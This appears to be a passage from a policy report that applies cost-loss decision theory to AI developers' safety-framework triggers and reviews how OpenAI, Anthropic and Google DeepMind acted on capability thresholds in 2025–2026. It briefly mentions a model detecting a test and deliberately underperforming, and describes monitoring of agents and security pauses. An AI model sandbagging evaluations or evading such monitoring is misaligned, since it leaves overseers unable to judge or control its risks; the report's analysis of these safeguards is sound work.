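Decisions can change outcomes as well as hide them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that people often build decision tools to predict observed outcomes without accounting for how past decisions affected those outcomes. Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" when a forecast leads people to act in ways that change the event it predicts.

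Suppose forecasters correctly forecast a 30% chance that a planned model will cross the biology threshold. The developer then removes the most dangerous biology papers from the training data, which lowers the chance to 5%. If this happens with many models, only about one in twenty will cross the threshold, and the forecasters will seem to be exaggerating. If they correct this apparent error by forecasting 5%, which is below the action probability of 0.1, the developer will leave the papers in and the chance will go back up to 30%.

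No forecast is right in this example. If the forecast is above 10%, the developer filters the data and the true figure is 5%, but if it is below 10%, the developer doesn't filter and the true figure is 30%.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, one for each thing the developer might do: 30% if it trains the model as planned and 5% if it filters the data. Both can be correct, and together they are more useful than a single forecast. If filtering costs 3, a developer that filters and then releases without further safeguards has an expected expense of 8 (3 for filtering plus 5 in expected harm), which is less than the 10 it would pay for safeguards. The experts who estimated the risk of an epidemic with and without a package of safeguards were giving conditional forecasts of this kind. Such forecasts are harder to check, though, because only one of the two conditions comes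 true for a given model.

Forecasts can also affect whether they come true. A widely read prediction that AI will soon do a month's work unaided might attract the money and staff that make it happen, or encourage companies to train their models for the test on which the prediction is based. A prediction that AI will soon be able to run cyberattacks might lead companies to restrict that ability or to withhold high hacking scores, as some respondents to the AI Digest survey thought they would.

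These effects are plausible, but it is hard to show that any published AI forecast has had them, because nobody can observe the same year without the forecast. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to improve their models at long tasks and coding, whatever forecasters said. A developer could learn a little about these effects by sealing some of its own forecasts until the outcomes are known. If the sealed forecasts are well calibrated and the ones managers saw are consistently too high, the managers' response is a likely explanation. The comparison works best if the developer picks which forecasts to seal at random, and it should leave out any that managers need for a safety decision.

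Forecasting what a model can do, instead of the harm it will cause, also reduces the problem. Conversation filters can prevent an attack without changing the underlying model's abilities, so a forecast of those abilities can still prove right after the developer acts on it.

### Commitments made on an earlier forecast

An outdated forecast can keep affecting decisions through the promises a developer made while it believed the forecast. Suppose the forecast chance of a crossing is 4% in March. The developer cancels work on safeguards, which would have cost 10, and promises its customers a release in October. In June, new evidence raises the chance to 20%. Rushed safeguards would now cost 15, and breaking the promise would cost another 10 in refunds and lost contracts.

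The cost of protecting has risen to 25, so the developer's action probability is now 25%. With a forecast of 20%, it will release the model without safeguards and accept an expected loss of 20. Without the promise, it would have paid 15 for safeguards, or only 10 if it had kept working on them since March.

The developer's decision in June follows the cost-loss rule correctly. The developer should ignore money it has already spent, such as on an advertising campaign, because it can't recover that money either way. But it can still avoid the penalty for breaking its promise, so the penalty belongs in C. The penalty is smaller for society, because a refund only moves money from the developer to its customers. If the whole penalty of 10 consists of refunds and business that moves to rivals, society's action probability is about 0.15 and it would want the model protected.

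A developer can calculate the expected loss from promising a release date before making the promise. In the earlier example, waiting for System A had an expected loss of 7.6. If a promise adds 10 to the loss from acting late, it raises the expected loss by 2.4 per model, to 10, because a warning comes 24% of the time. The promise is worth making only if the benefit of a firm date is greater than 2.4. The developer could avoid most of this added loss by promising a release in October "if the model passes its safety tests".

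Commitments can also reduce the cost of later protection. Suppose the developer builds safeguards after a false alarm and can adapt them to its next model at a cost of 4 instead of 10. The action probability for that model is then 0.04. Even when System A gives no warning, the chance of a crossing is 0.053, which is above 0.04, so the developer should protect every model and no longer needs System A. Because the developer can reuse the safeguards, the false alarm wasted less than they originally cost.

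### Learning or loosening

Developers often want to rewrite a trigger after it leads to a mistake. The new rule may be better, or the company may just be removing an obstacle to its next release. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which, especially since a company that is loosening its rules has an incentive to say it is applying what it learned.

A false alarm suggests that a warning means a somewhat lower probability of a crossing than the developer had thought. It gives no evidence about the loss (L) from a dangerous release, and usually little about the cost (C) of safeguards. The developer should therefore assign a somewhat lower probability to a crossing when the next warning comes, but keep the action probability, C/L, the same.

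| Reason for raising the action probability | New value | Does the reason support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards now cost 13 instead of 10 | 0.13 | Yes, if the cost is real and unavoidable |
| Safeguards stop only half the loss | 0.2 | Yes, though better safeguards may be the right response |
| The last warning was false | Any | No, because C and L haven't changed |
| A rival is about to release a similar model without safeguards | 0.2 | Only if it really halves the loss averted, and not if every company reasons this way |

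The developer next checks whether there are enough errors to justify the change. Suppose it knows the true outcome for all 100 models in System A's record. Warnings were right 16 times out of 24, so the next 137 warnings would all have to be false before the probability of a crossing after a warning fell below 0.1. A crossing followed "no warning" 4 times out of 76, and only four more misses in a row would raise that probability to 0.1, where "no warning" would no longer be reassuring.

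With a shorter record, each error counts for more. If the developer's confidence in System A rested on the equivalent of ten models in the same proportions, a single miss would justify protecting every model, but it would still take 14 false alarms in a row to justify ignoring the warnings. So a company may be justified in going back to always protecting after one miss, but almost certainly not in stopping protection after one false alarm.

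Anyone assessing a new rule also needs to know how it changed both false alarms and misses. Warning less often could halve System A's false-alarm rate to 0.05, but if the hit rate fell from 0.8 to 0.6 as a result, the average expense would rise from 6.4 to 9.6. The developer could still cite the lower false-alarm rate and announce that its evaluations had become more precise.

American tornado forecasters seem to have become more reluctant to issue warnings after 2011, when tornadoes killed hundreds of people and investigators blamed false alarms for some residents' complacency. Between 2011 and 2015, the share of warnings that proved false fell from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Better skill would have reduced false alarms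 without such a large drop in detection, so it looks more like forecasters of similar skill issued fewer warnings.

Issuing fewer warnings could still have been the right choice. If each warning covers one tornado, forecasters issued about 278 warnings for every 100 tornadoes in 2011 and 193 in 2015. That is 85 fewer warnings, but they also missed 17 more of every 100 tornadoes. Before counting any gain in trust, that trade is worthwhile only for people whose cost-loss ratio is above 17/85, or 0.2. For someone with a ratio of 0.1, it is worthwhile only if fewer warnings make people noticeably more willing to take shelter. This is only a rough guide, because tornadoes vary from year to year and some of the missed ones were probably weak.

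A developer can run the same check by applying its old and new rules to every past model, not just the one that went wrong. The comparison should count the decisions that change, because the size of a change in the trigger may not match its effect. With System A, the developer makes the same decisions at any action probability between 0.053 and 0.667. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 would make the developer protect everything, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 would change no decisions until a forecaster produced a message between those two values.

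The direction of changes over several years is also informative. If loosening and tightening were equally likely each time, five loosenings in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. A trend in costs could also explain such a run, but safeguards that become cheaper with practice should lower the action probability.

The timing of a rule change is perhaps the easiest thing for an outsider to check. A new rule should apply only to models whose forecasts and test results haven't come in yet, and the old rule should still govern the release under review. The developer should write down how many warnings and false alarms it expects under the new rule. If the new rule protects fewer models, the developer should test those that lose protection most thoroughly, since any additional misses will be among them.

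## Whether safety-framework triggers can produce decision value

The calculations so far give seven conditions that a trigger has to meet before it can lower the expected expense of a release decision:

1. The trigger changes what the developer does.
2. The evidence can move the probability of a crossing from one side of the action probability, p*, to the other.
3. The warning comes early enough to prepare the action.
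4. The level of the trigger reflects what protection costs and what losses it prevents.
5. The evidence measures the ability that causes the harm.
6. The developer carries out the action when it falls due.
7. Somebody records the outcomes, so that the developer can correct its errors.

Suppose the developer in the running example adopts a trigger based on System A, protecting after a warning and otherwise releasing without safeguards. If everything works, the average expense is 6.4 per model, compared with 10 for always protecting. Each of the other rows covers a case where one thing goes wrong.

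| What goes wrong | Average expense | V |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 | 0.45 |
| The developer protects every model regardless of the result | 10 | 0 |
| "No warning" can't bring the probability below 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| The result comes after the last date for starting safeguards | 10 | 0 |
| The developer acts only above 0.7 instead of above 0.1 | 20 | −1.25 |
| The test has no connection with the dangerous ability | 17.6 | −0.95 |
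| Managers act on only half the warnings | 13.2 | −0.4 |
| Nobody records outcomes | 6.4 at first | 0.45 at first |

The rows with an expense of 10 assume that the developer notices the problem and goes back to protecting every model. A developer that kept relying on late warnings would have an expense of 20. A faulty trigger can be worse than no trigger, because the developer releases models without the protection they would otherwise have had.

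Missing records do no harm until a system's performance changes. If System A's hit rate fell from 0.8 to 0.5, perhaps because newer models behaved differently under test, the expense would rise to 11.8. Without a record of outcomes, the developer would have no reason to stop using System A.

### The frameworks and their revisions

OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and the second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. The second version sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A "High" model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known pathogen. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

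In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". No new Preparedness Framework was among the posts dated 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page, so the April 2025 version appears to be the current one.

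In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced the first Critical model on 1 September 2026, still links to the April 2025 announcement when it mentions the framework.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy of September 2023 defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, has sections on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and external review of those reports. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, with the same main sections.

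Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", and pairs them with early-warning tests. A model that reaches a test's "alert threshold" may reach the critical level before the next round of testing.

### What a crossing obliges the developer to do

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before its release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. As written, both thresholds change what the developer does.

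The High threshold will matter less over time, though. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most releases may need few new ones. The developer's best choice may then be to protect every model, as in the earlier case of reusable safeguards. That would leave the trigger with no decision value, but it would be a good outcome, since protection would have become easy enough to be routine.

It is less clear what a crossing now obliges Anthropic to do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin as saying that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. If a crossing leads to a published report instead of a pause, the report can have decision value only if someone else, such as a regulator or a large customer, acts on it. An analyst would then need to know that party's costs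 and losses, and whether the report reaches them in time.

### Evidence that can change the decision

OpenAI begins with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can recommend treating the model as having crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which might be a laboratory study or a review by outside experts.

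The framework calls for tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the hit rate (0.8 for System A), and precision is the share of warnings that prove right (0.667 for System A). OpenAI gives no minimum for either figure, so an outsider can't work out whether a reassuring result would bring the probability below a given level.

OpenAI also treats a one-time test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users may later find better ways to bring out a model's abilities. To reduce this underestimation, it tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and gives it the best available software tools. This should raise the hit rate, but a high score is still stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety.

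The value of a deep dive also depends on whether it follows a warning. Suppose a deep dive is as accurate as System A, its errors are independent of System A's, and safeguards still cost 10 afterwards. If System A gives no warning, releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of 5.3. A deep dive reduces the expected loss to 2.4, so it is worth up to about 2.8. After a warning, a deep dive is worth nothing, because even a reassuring result would leave the probability at 0.31 and the developer would still use safeguards. It could change that decision only if its hit rate were above 0.95.

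OpenAI's procedure seems to follow the less useful order. If the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the committee may recommend no further action. For Critical thresholds, the framework mentions deep dives on models whose test results suggest they "may possess or may be nearing" the threshold. A deep dive after a high score can help the developer choose safeguards, but the developer in the example would gain more from checking low scores, because it releases the model without safeguards when scores are low.

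### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Developers sometimes protect a model without concluding that it is dangerous. Under this precautionary classification, they treat a model as past a threshold because tests can't show that it isn't. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, when its preliminary finding was that "we cannot rule out the critical capability level at this time", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. The approach comes from OpenAI's practice, and the phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't appear in its framework's procedure for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

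As a decision rule, "cannot rule out" means that the developer protects unless the probability of a crossing is below r, the level at which it would consider a crossing ruled out. So r is the action probability. It is presumably low, but OpenAI hasn't stated it. One team might say "cannot rule out" at 2% and another at 30%, and a reader couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The opposite rule is to protect only when there is definitive evidence. The table compares both rules with the cost-loss rule for a developer that uses System A. The values for the two vague rules are illustrative.

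| Rule | Action probability | After a warning (0.667) | After no warning (0.053) | Average expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect unless a crossing is ruled out | 0.01 | Protect | Protect | 10 |
| Cost-loss rule | 0.1 | Protect | Release | 6.4 |
| Protect only on definitive evidence | 0.95 | Release | Release | 20 |

If the developer doesn't know its action probability but thinks it is low, caution is the cheaper mistake.

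An action probability of 0.01 would be right if the loss were larger. If safeguards cost 10, it implies that releasing a model that has crossed the threshold causes an expected loss of 1,000, rather than 100. That could be reasonable for an ability that might lead to millions of deaths. If a developer stated r, outsiders could judge whether it had such a loss in mind.

Once a developer can't rule out a crossing, only reassuring evidence can change whether it protects the model. To be reassuring enough, the test has to satisfy

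s/(1 − s) × (1 − H)/(1 − F) < r/(1 − r)

The left-hand side is the odds of a crossing after the test gives no warning. With F at 0.1, the hit rate has to be above these values:

| Probability that counts as "ruled out" | Hit rate needed if s = 0.2 | Hit rate needed if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

System A, with a hit rate of 0.8, narrowly fails to rule out a crossing at 5% and falls far short at 1%. A track record can't establish a hit rate of 0.96 either. For 95% confidence, the test would have to catch every one of about 80 models known to have crossed, and nobody has that many. The reassurance has to come from other evidence, such as the model's repeated failure at an easy step that every attack requires, provided the testers tried hard to help it succeed.

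Alarming evidence can still matter if a stronger safeguard is available. For example, a developer might restrict a model when it can't rule out that the model has crossed a capability threshold, and stop developing the model once the crossing is confirmed. If both findings lead to the same safeguards, further tests are worth running only if they might rule out a crossing or help design the safeguards.

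The rule does give a developer a reason to improve its tests, because a company that must protect a model until it can show the model is safe saves money by finding convincing evidence of safety. If it had to add protections only after finding definitive evidence of danger, it would save money, at least in the short run, by not searching hard for that evidence.

### Time to prepare

OpenAI's framework attaches different actions to different degrees of confidence. Here they are, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

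| Wording | Action |
|---|---|
| "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" | Test the model under the framework |
| "appears likely to cross a capability threshold" | Start work on safeguards |
| Committee determines that the model has crossed | Recommend the safeguards for that threshold |

This is sensible, because testing is cheaper than building safeguards and can begin at a lower probability. But "likely" usually means more than 50%, and in March the developer in the running example puts the chance of a crossing at 20%. If safeguards will cost 30 in June, the developer should start building them in March, as shown earlier. If there is no time to build them after June, waiting until a crossing "appears likely" would leave the developer unprotected, at an expected loss of 20. OpenAI's wording allows an earlier start but doesn't require one.

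The framework also uses forecasts elsewhere. OpenAI will choose a partly trained version of a model for testing if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. Models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" the Critical level need extra safeguards while still in development. The Safety Advisory Group recommends investments that OpenAI expects future models to need. None of these clauses gives a probability, a forecasting method or a deadline.

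In OpenAI's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, lead time depends on the choice of indicator. One sign of a Critical model is that it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator", and waiting to confirm it would leave little time to prepare. The alternative sign, a superhuman AI research scientist, is a "leading indicator". The lower High threshold also gives some warning, since OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on safeguards for the Critical level by the time a model reaches it.

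Google DeepMind's alert thresholds address lead time directly, but they need to allow for the time it takes to build safeguards as well as the gap between tests. Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 70, scores rise by three points a month, tests happen every three months and safeguards take four months to build. An alert threshold that covers only the gap between tests would be 70 − 3 × 3 = 61. A model scoring 60 would not trigger an alert. Three months later it would score 69 and be about ten days from the capability threshold, which is too late to build the safeguards in time.

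Allowing for the safeguards as well gives

alert threshold = capability threshold − growth rate × (time between tests + time to build safeguards)

or 70 − 3 × 7 = 49. If scores rose by five points a month, it would be 35. The alert threshold therefore relies on a forecast of the growth rate, and the developer would have to lower it whenever progress sped up. It would also raise more false alarms, since many models scoring 49 would never get to 70 before their successors replaced them.

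Anthropic has used a forecast to classify itself as past one of its thresholds, which is AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company said it had crossed this threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its general pace of progress. It had not observed such an effect from current models. A threshold that a developer can meet on expectations gives it more time to prepare than one that requires measured results, though the value of that time depends on what the developer does with it.

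Developers can also gain time by slowing development. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait applies to every new frontier model whatever the forecast, so it isn't a trigger. It can make triggers more useful by leaving time for tests and safeguards, but only those that take less than two weeks.

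### Costs, losses and the level of the threshold

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition specifies the size of the harm, but L in the cost-loss rule also depends on how likely an unprotected model is to cause it.

In this example, a disaster would cost $200 billion, and safeguards costing $100 million would prevent it completely. All the figures are invented except the order of magnitude of the damage. If an unprotected model that has crossed the capability threshold has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, L is $2 billion and the action probability is 5%. If the chance is 0.1%, L is $200 million and the action probability is 50%. Two developers facing these different chances could both use OpenAI's definition of severe harm and the same capability threshold, but they should act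 on very different evidence.

The framework also doesn't quantify "sufficiently minimize", so the loss that remains with safeguards in place, R, is unknown. OpenAI does estimate the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report for each release, and its leaders then decide whether to accept that risk. A company could use such reports to apply the cost-loss rule internally, but outsiders would need the figures to check whether it had.

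OpenAI measures how much more a model helps a novice than the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline makes it possible to compare models from different years, but the relevant comparison for a release decision is with what the novice could use today, including rival models. If a rival's model already provides most of the same help, safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm.

A separate clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Since the other release must already have happened, OpenAI can't lower its safeguards just because it expects competitors to be careless. Remaining more protective than the other developer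 is a weak requirement, though, because that developer may have almost no safeguards.

### Tests and the harms they stand for

OpenAI says its automated tests measure "proxies" for its capability thresholds. The biology tests cover information needed at five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. These tests need few enough resources to run on every model. But in the laboratory trial described earlier, language models that did well on written biology tests gave novices little or no measurable help. OpenAI lists laboratory studies among its deep dives, which happen only when someone requests them.

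A developer can also measure the right ability and still learn little about the harm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early-warning threshold should come before the danger. Crossing it should therefore prompt preparation, but treating the crossing as a disaster in progress would overstate L.

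OpenAI's leaders have since proposed capability limits based mainly on perplexity, a measure much further from any particular harm, and partly on other tests. They want the industry to set these limits and make developers prove that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding the limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better.

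Perplexity tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power, so a trigger based on it would be easier to forecast than one based on hacking or virology. But a good forecast of perplexity is useful only if perplexity tracks danger, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could have the same perplexity while only one could carry out a cyberattack. Perplexity values are also hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published ones because they depend on its internal code.

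OpenAI's proposed criteria for crossing the first limit focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Losing that ability is closer to a cause of harm than a change in perplexity is, at least for the danger of losing control of a model.

### Who carries out the action

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. They can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

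These arrangements leave the decision to people whose costs and losses may differ from society's. In the earlier example, a developer that bore a fifth of the losses had an action probability of 0.5, while society's was 0.1. Protecting is the better choice for both after a warning from System A, which puts the probability at 0.667. At a forecast of 0.3, protecting is still better for society but not for the developer. In uncertain cases like this, leaders have both a reason to override their advisers and an argument for doing so.

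OpenAI's leaders say common standards would reduce this pressure, because a careful company would no longer fall behind less careful competitors. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

### Legal duties

Laws now back up parts of the frameworks. GovAI counts California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the regulations built on them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Ignoring a published trigger is therefore riskier, although the fine alone would hardly deter a company that stood to lose $100 million in sales from a delay. The law also lets each developer set its own thresholds, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

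The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further on forecasts. Signatories define tiers of risk and must estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

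Forecasting when a company will reach the next tier could give developers the lead time that most triggers lack, but the format matters. Someone who knows only that the company expects to reach it between 2027 and 2029 can't apply the cost-loss rule to a release planned for March 2027. A probability distribution would give the chance of a crossing by that date. It could also be scored later, whereas a wide range of dates is hard to prove wrong.

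Developers have started writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework", which according to Calvin has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. A developer with two frameworks could meet its legal duties under the weaker one and leave the triggers with more demanding actions voluntary.

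### Records of forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI documents the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasons. For major releases it publishes the scope of the tests, the results in each area and its reasons for going ahead. An outsider could use this to reconstruct the part of System A's table that covers what the tests found. The framework doesn't call for publishing forecasts next to what happened, so outsiders can't calculate the forecasts' hit rate.

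Anthropic keeps something closer to a forecasting record in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. On 19 February 2026 it set itself the goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses). It had "moderate confidence" of meeting the goal by the target date of 1 January 2027, and it finished on 6 October.

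The entry has a date, a level of confidence and an outcome, but "moderate confidence" can't be scored. If Anthropic had said 60%, its Brier score for this goal would be 0.16. Anthropic also judged its own success, and a company can influence whether it meets its goals by assigning more staff to them.

The record is more useful for estimating preparation times. Anthropic allowed 316 days for the work and took 229. With a few dozen such entries, a developer could estimate how long safeguards take in practice, which it needs to know before it can set an alert threshold or decide whether to wait for another forecast. To measure how accurate its capability forecasts are, it would have to keep a separate list of predicted crossings.

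### How the frameworks score

| Condition | What helps | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an action | OpenAI requires safeguards at High and Critical | Critics say Anthropic no longer commits to pausing on its own |
| Evidence can cross p* | OpenAI has deep dives and scores fixed in advance | No stated p*, hit rate or false-alarm rate |
| Early enough | Google DeepMind has alert thresholds; Anthropic has acted on expected progress | OpenAI must start on safeguards only when a crossing "appears likely" |
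| Reflects costs and losses | OpenAI defines severe harm | No chance of harm after a crossing, and no cost of safeguards |
| Measures the cause of harm | OpenAI's deep dives can include laboratory studies | Routine tests use proxies |
| Action carried out | OpenAI's board can reverse decisions; some laws apply | Company leaders make the final decision |
| Outcomes recorded | Anthropic archives its safety goals with dates and results | No comparable list of capability forecasts |

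Outside reviewers have also found the frameworks weak on numbers. In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

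Numerical limits on tolerable risk and capability thresholds for pausing development were among the most common gaps. A developer needs these to set a level for its trigger and attach an action to it. However, the scores measure how a framework compares with good practice, and may be a poor guide to its expected savings. Thorough procedures would raise a company's score even if no test result could change its decision. The assessment also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy.

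### Judgement or fixed rules

Developers have good reasons for not reducing a release decision to a number. A test may be faulty, or a model may have detected it and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI therefore bases its decision on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how reliable the tests were. A threshold written in 2023 could also easily require the wrong safeguards in 2026. Anthropic argues on its policy page that governing risk in a fast-moving field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and when it introduced version 3.0, it said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits from more than two years of experience.

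Critics reply that flexible frameworks contain too few firm commitments to hold a company to. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch considered the second version clearly better than the first and more sensibly structured. But it objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Calvin made a similar complaint about the third version of Anthropic's framework.

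Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that Anthropic had made even though they hurt the company, including its strict biology filters, its delay of the Mythos model and its support for SB 53. Mowshowitz accepts that they hurt it substantially, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes chooses caution, but weaker evidence of what it will do next time, which a commitment is meant to establish.

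The running example suggests how to keep most of the benefit of judgement. Suppose experienced staff look at the 76 models in 100 for which System A gave no warning, and add safeguards to five of them, two of which are dangerous. The extra safeguards cost 50 in total and prevent losses of 200, so the average expense per model falls from 6.4 to 4.9.

Suppose the same staff can also overrule warnings, and they persuade the developer not to protect two dangerous models. This adds 180 to the total, more than the 150 their good judgement saved. A framework could avoid this problem by letting staff add protection freely but requiring the board or a regulator to approve any decision to waive it. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" can lead to either more or less protection, and the same leaders make the final decision in both cases.

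## What happened when triggers were reached, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks in force when their models began to approach capability thresholds in 2025. Over the next 18 months the companies added safeguards, paused training, restricted access and cancelled a release. Test results and accidents prompted most of these decisions, but a few came weeks or months after a company had warned that its next model might cross a threshold.

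### The first precautionary classifications

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include filters that screen conversations for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and tighter security around the model's weights. In May it applied them to that model, Claude Opus 4. In a small test, people using Opus 4 had scored about two and a half times as high on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people using only the internet. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold requiring ASL-3, but said it could no longer rule that out.

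Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day as its strongest model but gave only the stronger one ASL-3 safeguards. It judged that its tests ruled out a threshold crossing for the smaller model but not for the stronger one. No other case from these two years comes as close to a controlled comparison, because the same company applied the same rule to both models at the same time. Anthropic might have given its strongest model extra protection even without a rule, but the different treatment of the two models is good evidence that the trigger affected what it did.

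OpenAI's first case also followed a warning. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its models were approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025, and it published its plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and treated it as High, although OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

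Nobody knows whether these two classifications were false alarms. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices got no clear benefit from models of the same period, but the trial was small and tested only part of what an attacker would have to do. The absence of an attack also proves very little, because both companies had protected their models.

OpenAI's models solved 27% of the problems in a set of hacking contests in August 2025 and 76% by November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. In December OpenAI warned that future models could reach its High threshold for cyberattacks. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as having reached that threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

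If that was a false alarm, it was probably only a few months early. OpenAI later placed GPT-5.6 Sol, a more capable model, at High as well, and says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. OpenAI would therefore have needed to do most of this work soon anyway, and acting too early would have meant a few months of extra friction for users.

### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day. The conclusion was a provisional measurement, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. Help Net Security reported at the time that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

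OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules, which called for isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

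On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the evidence about Astra and a July security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. Eleven days after the first announcement, a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold because OpenAI hadn't yet moved them to systems that met the new rules.

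OpenAI acknowledged that the new rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, one of the few components of C that any developer has published. One of its new procedures works like a small trigger. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. Pausing one job needlessly does little harm, so the action probability can be very low.

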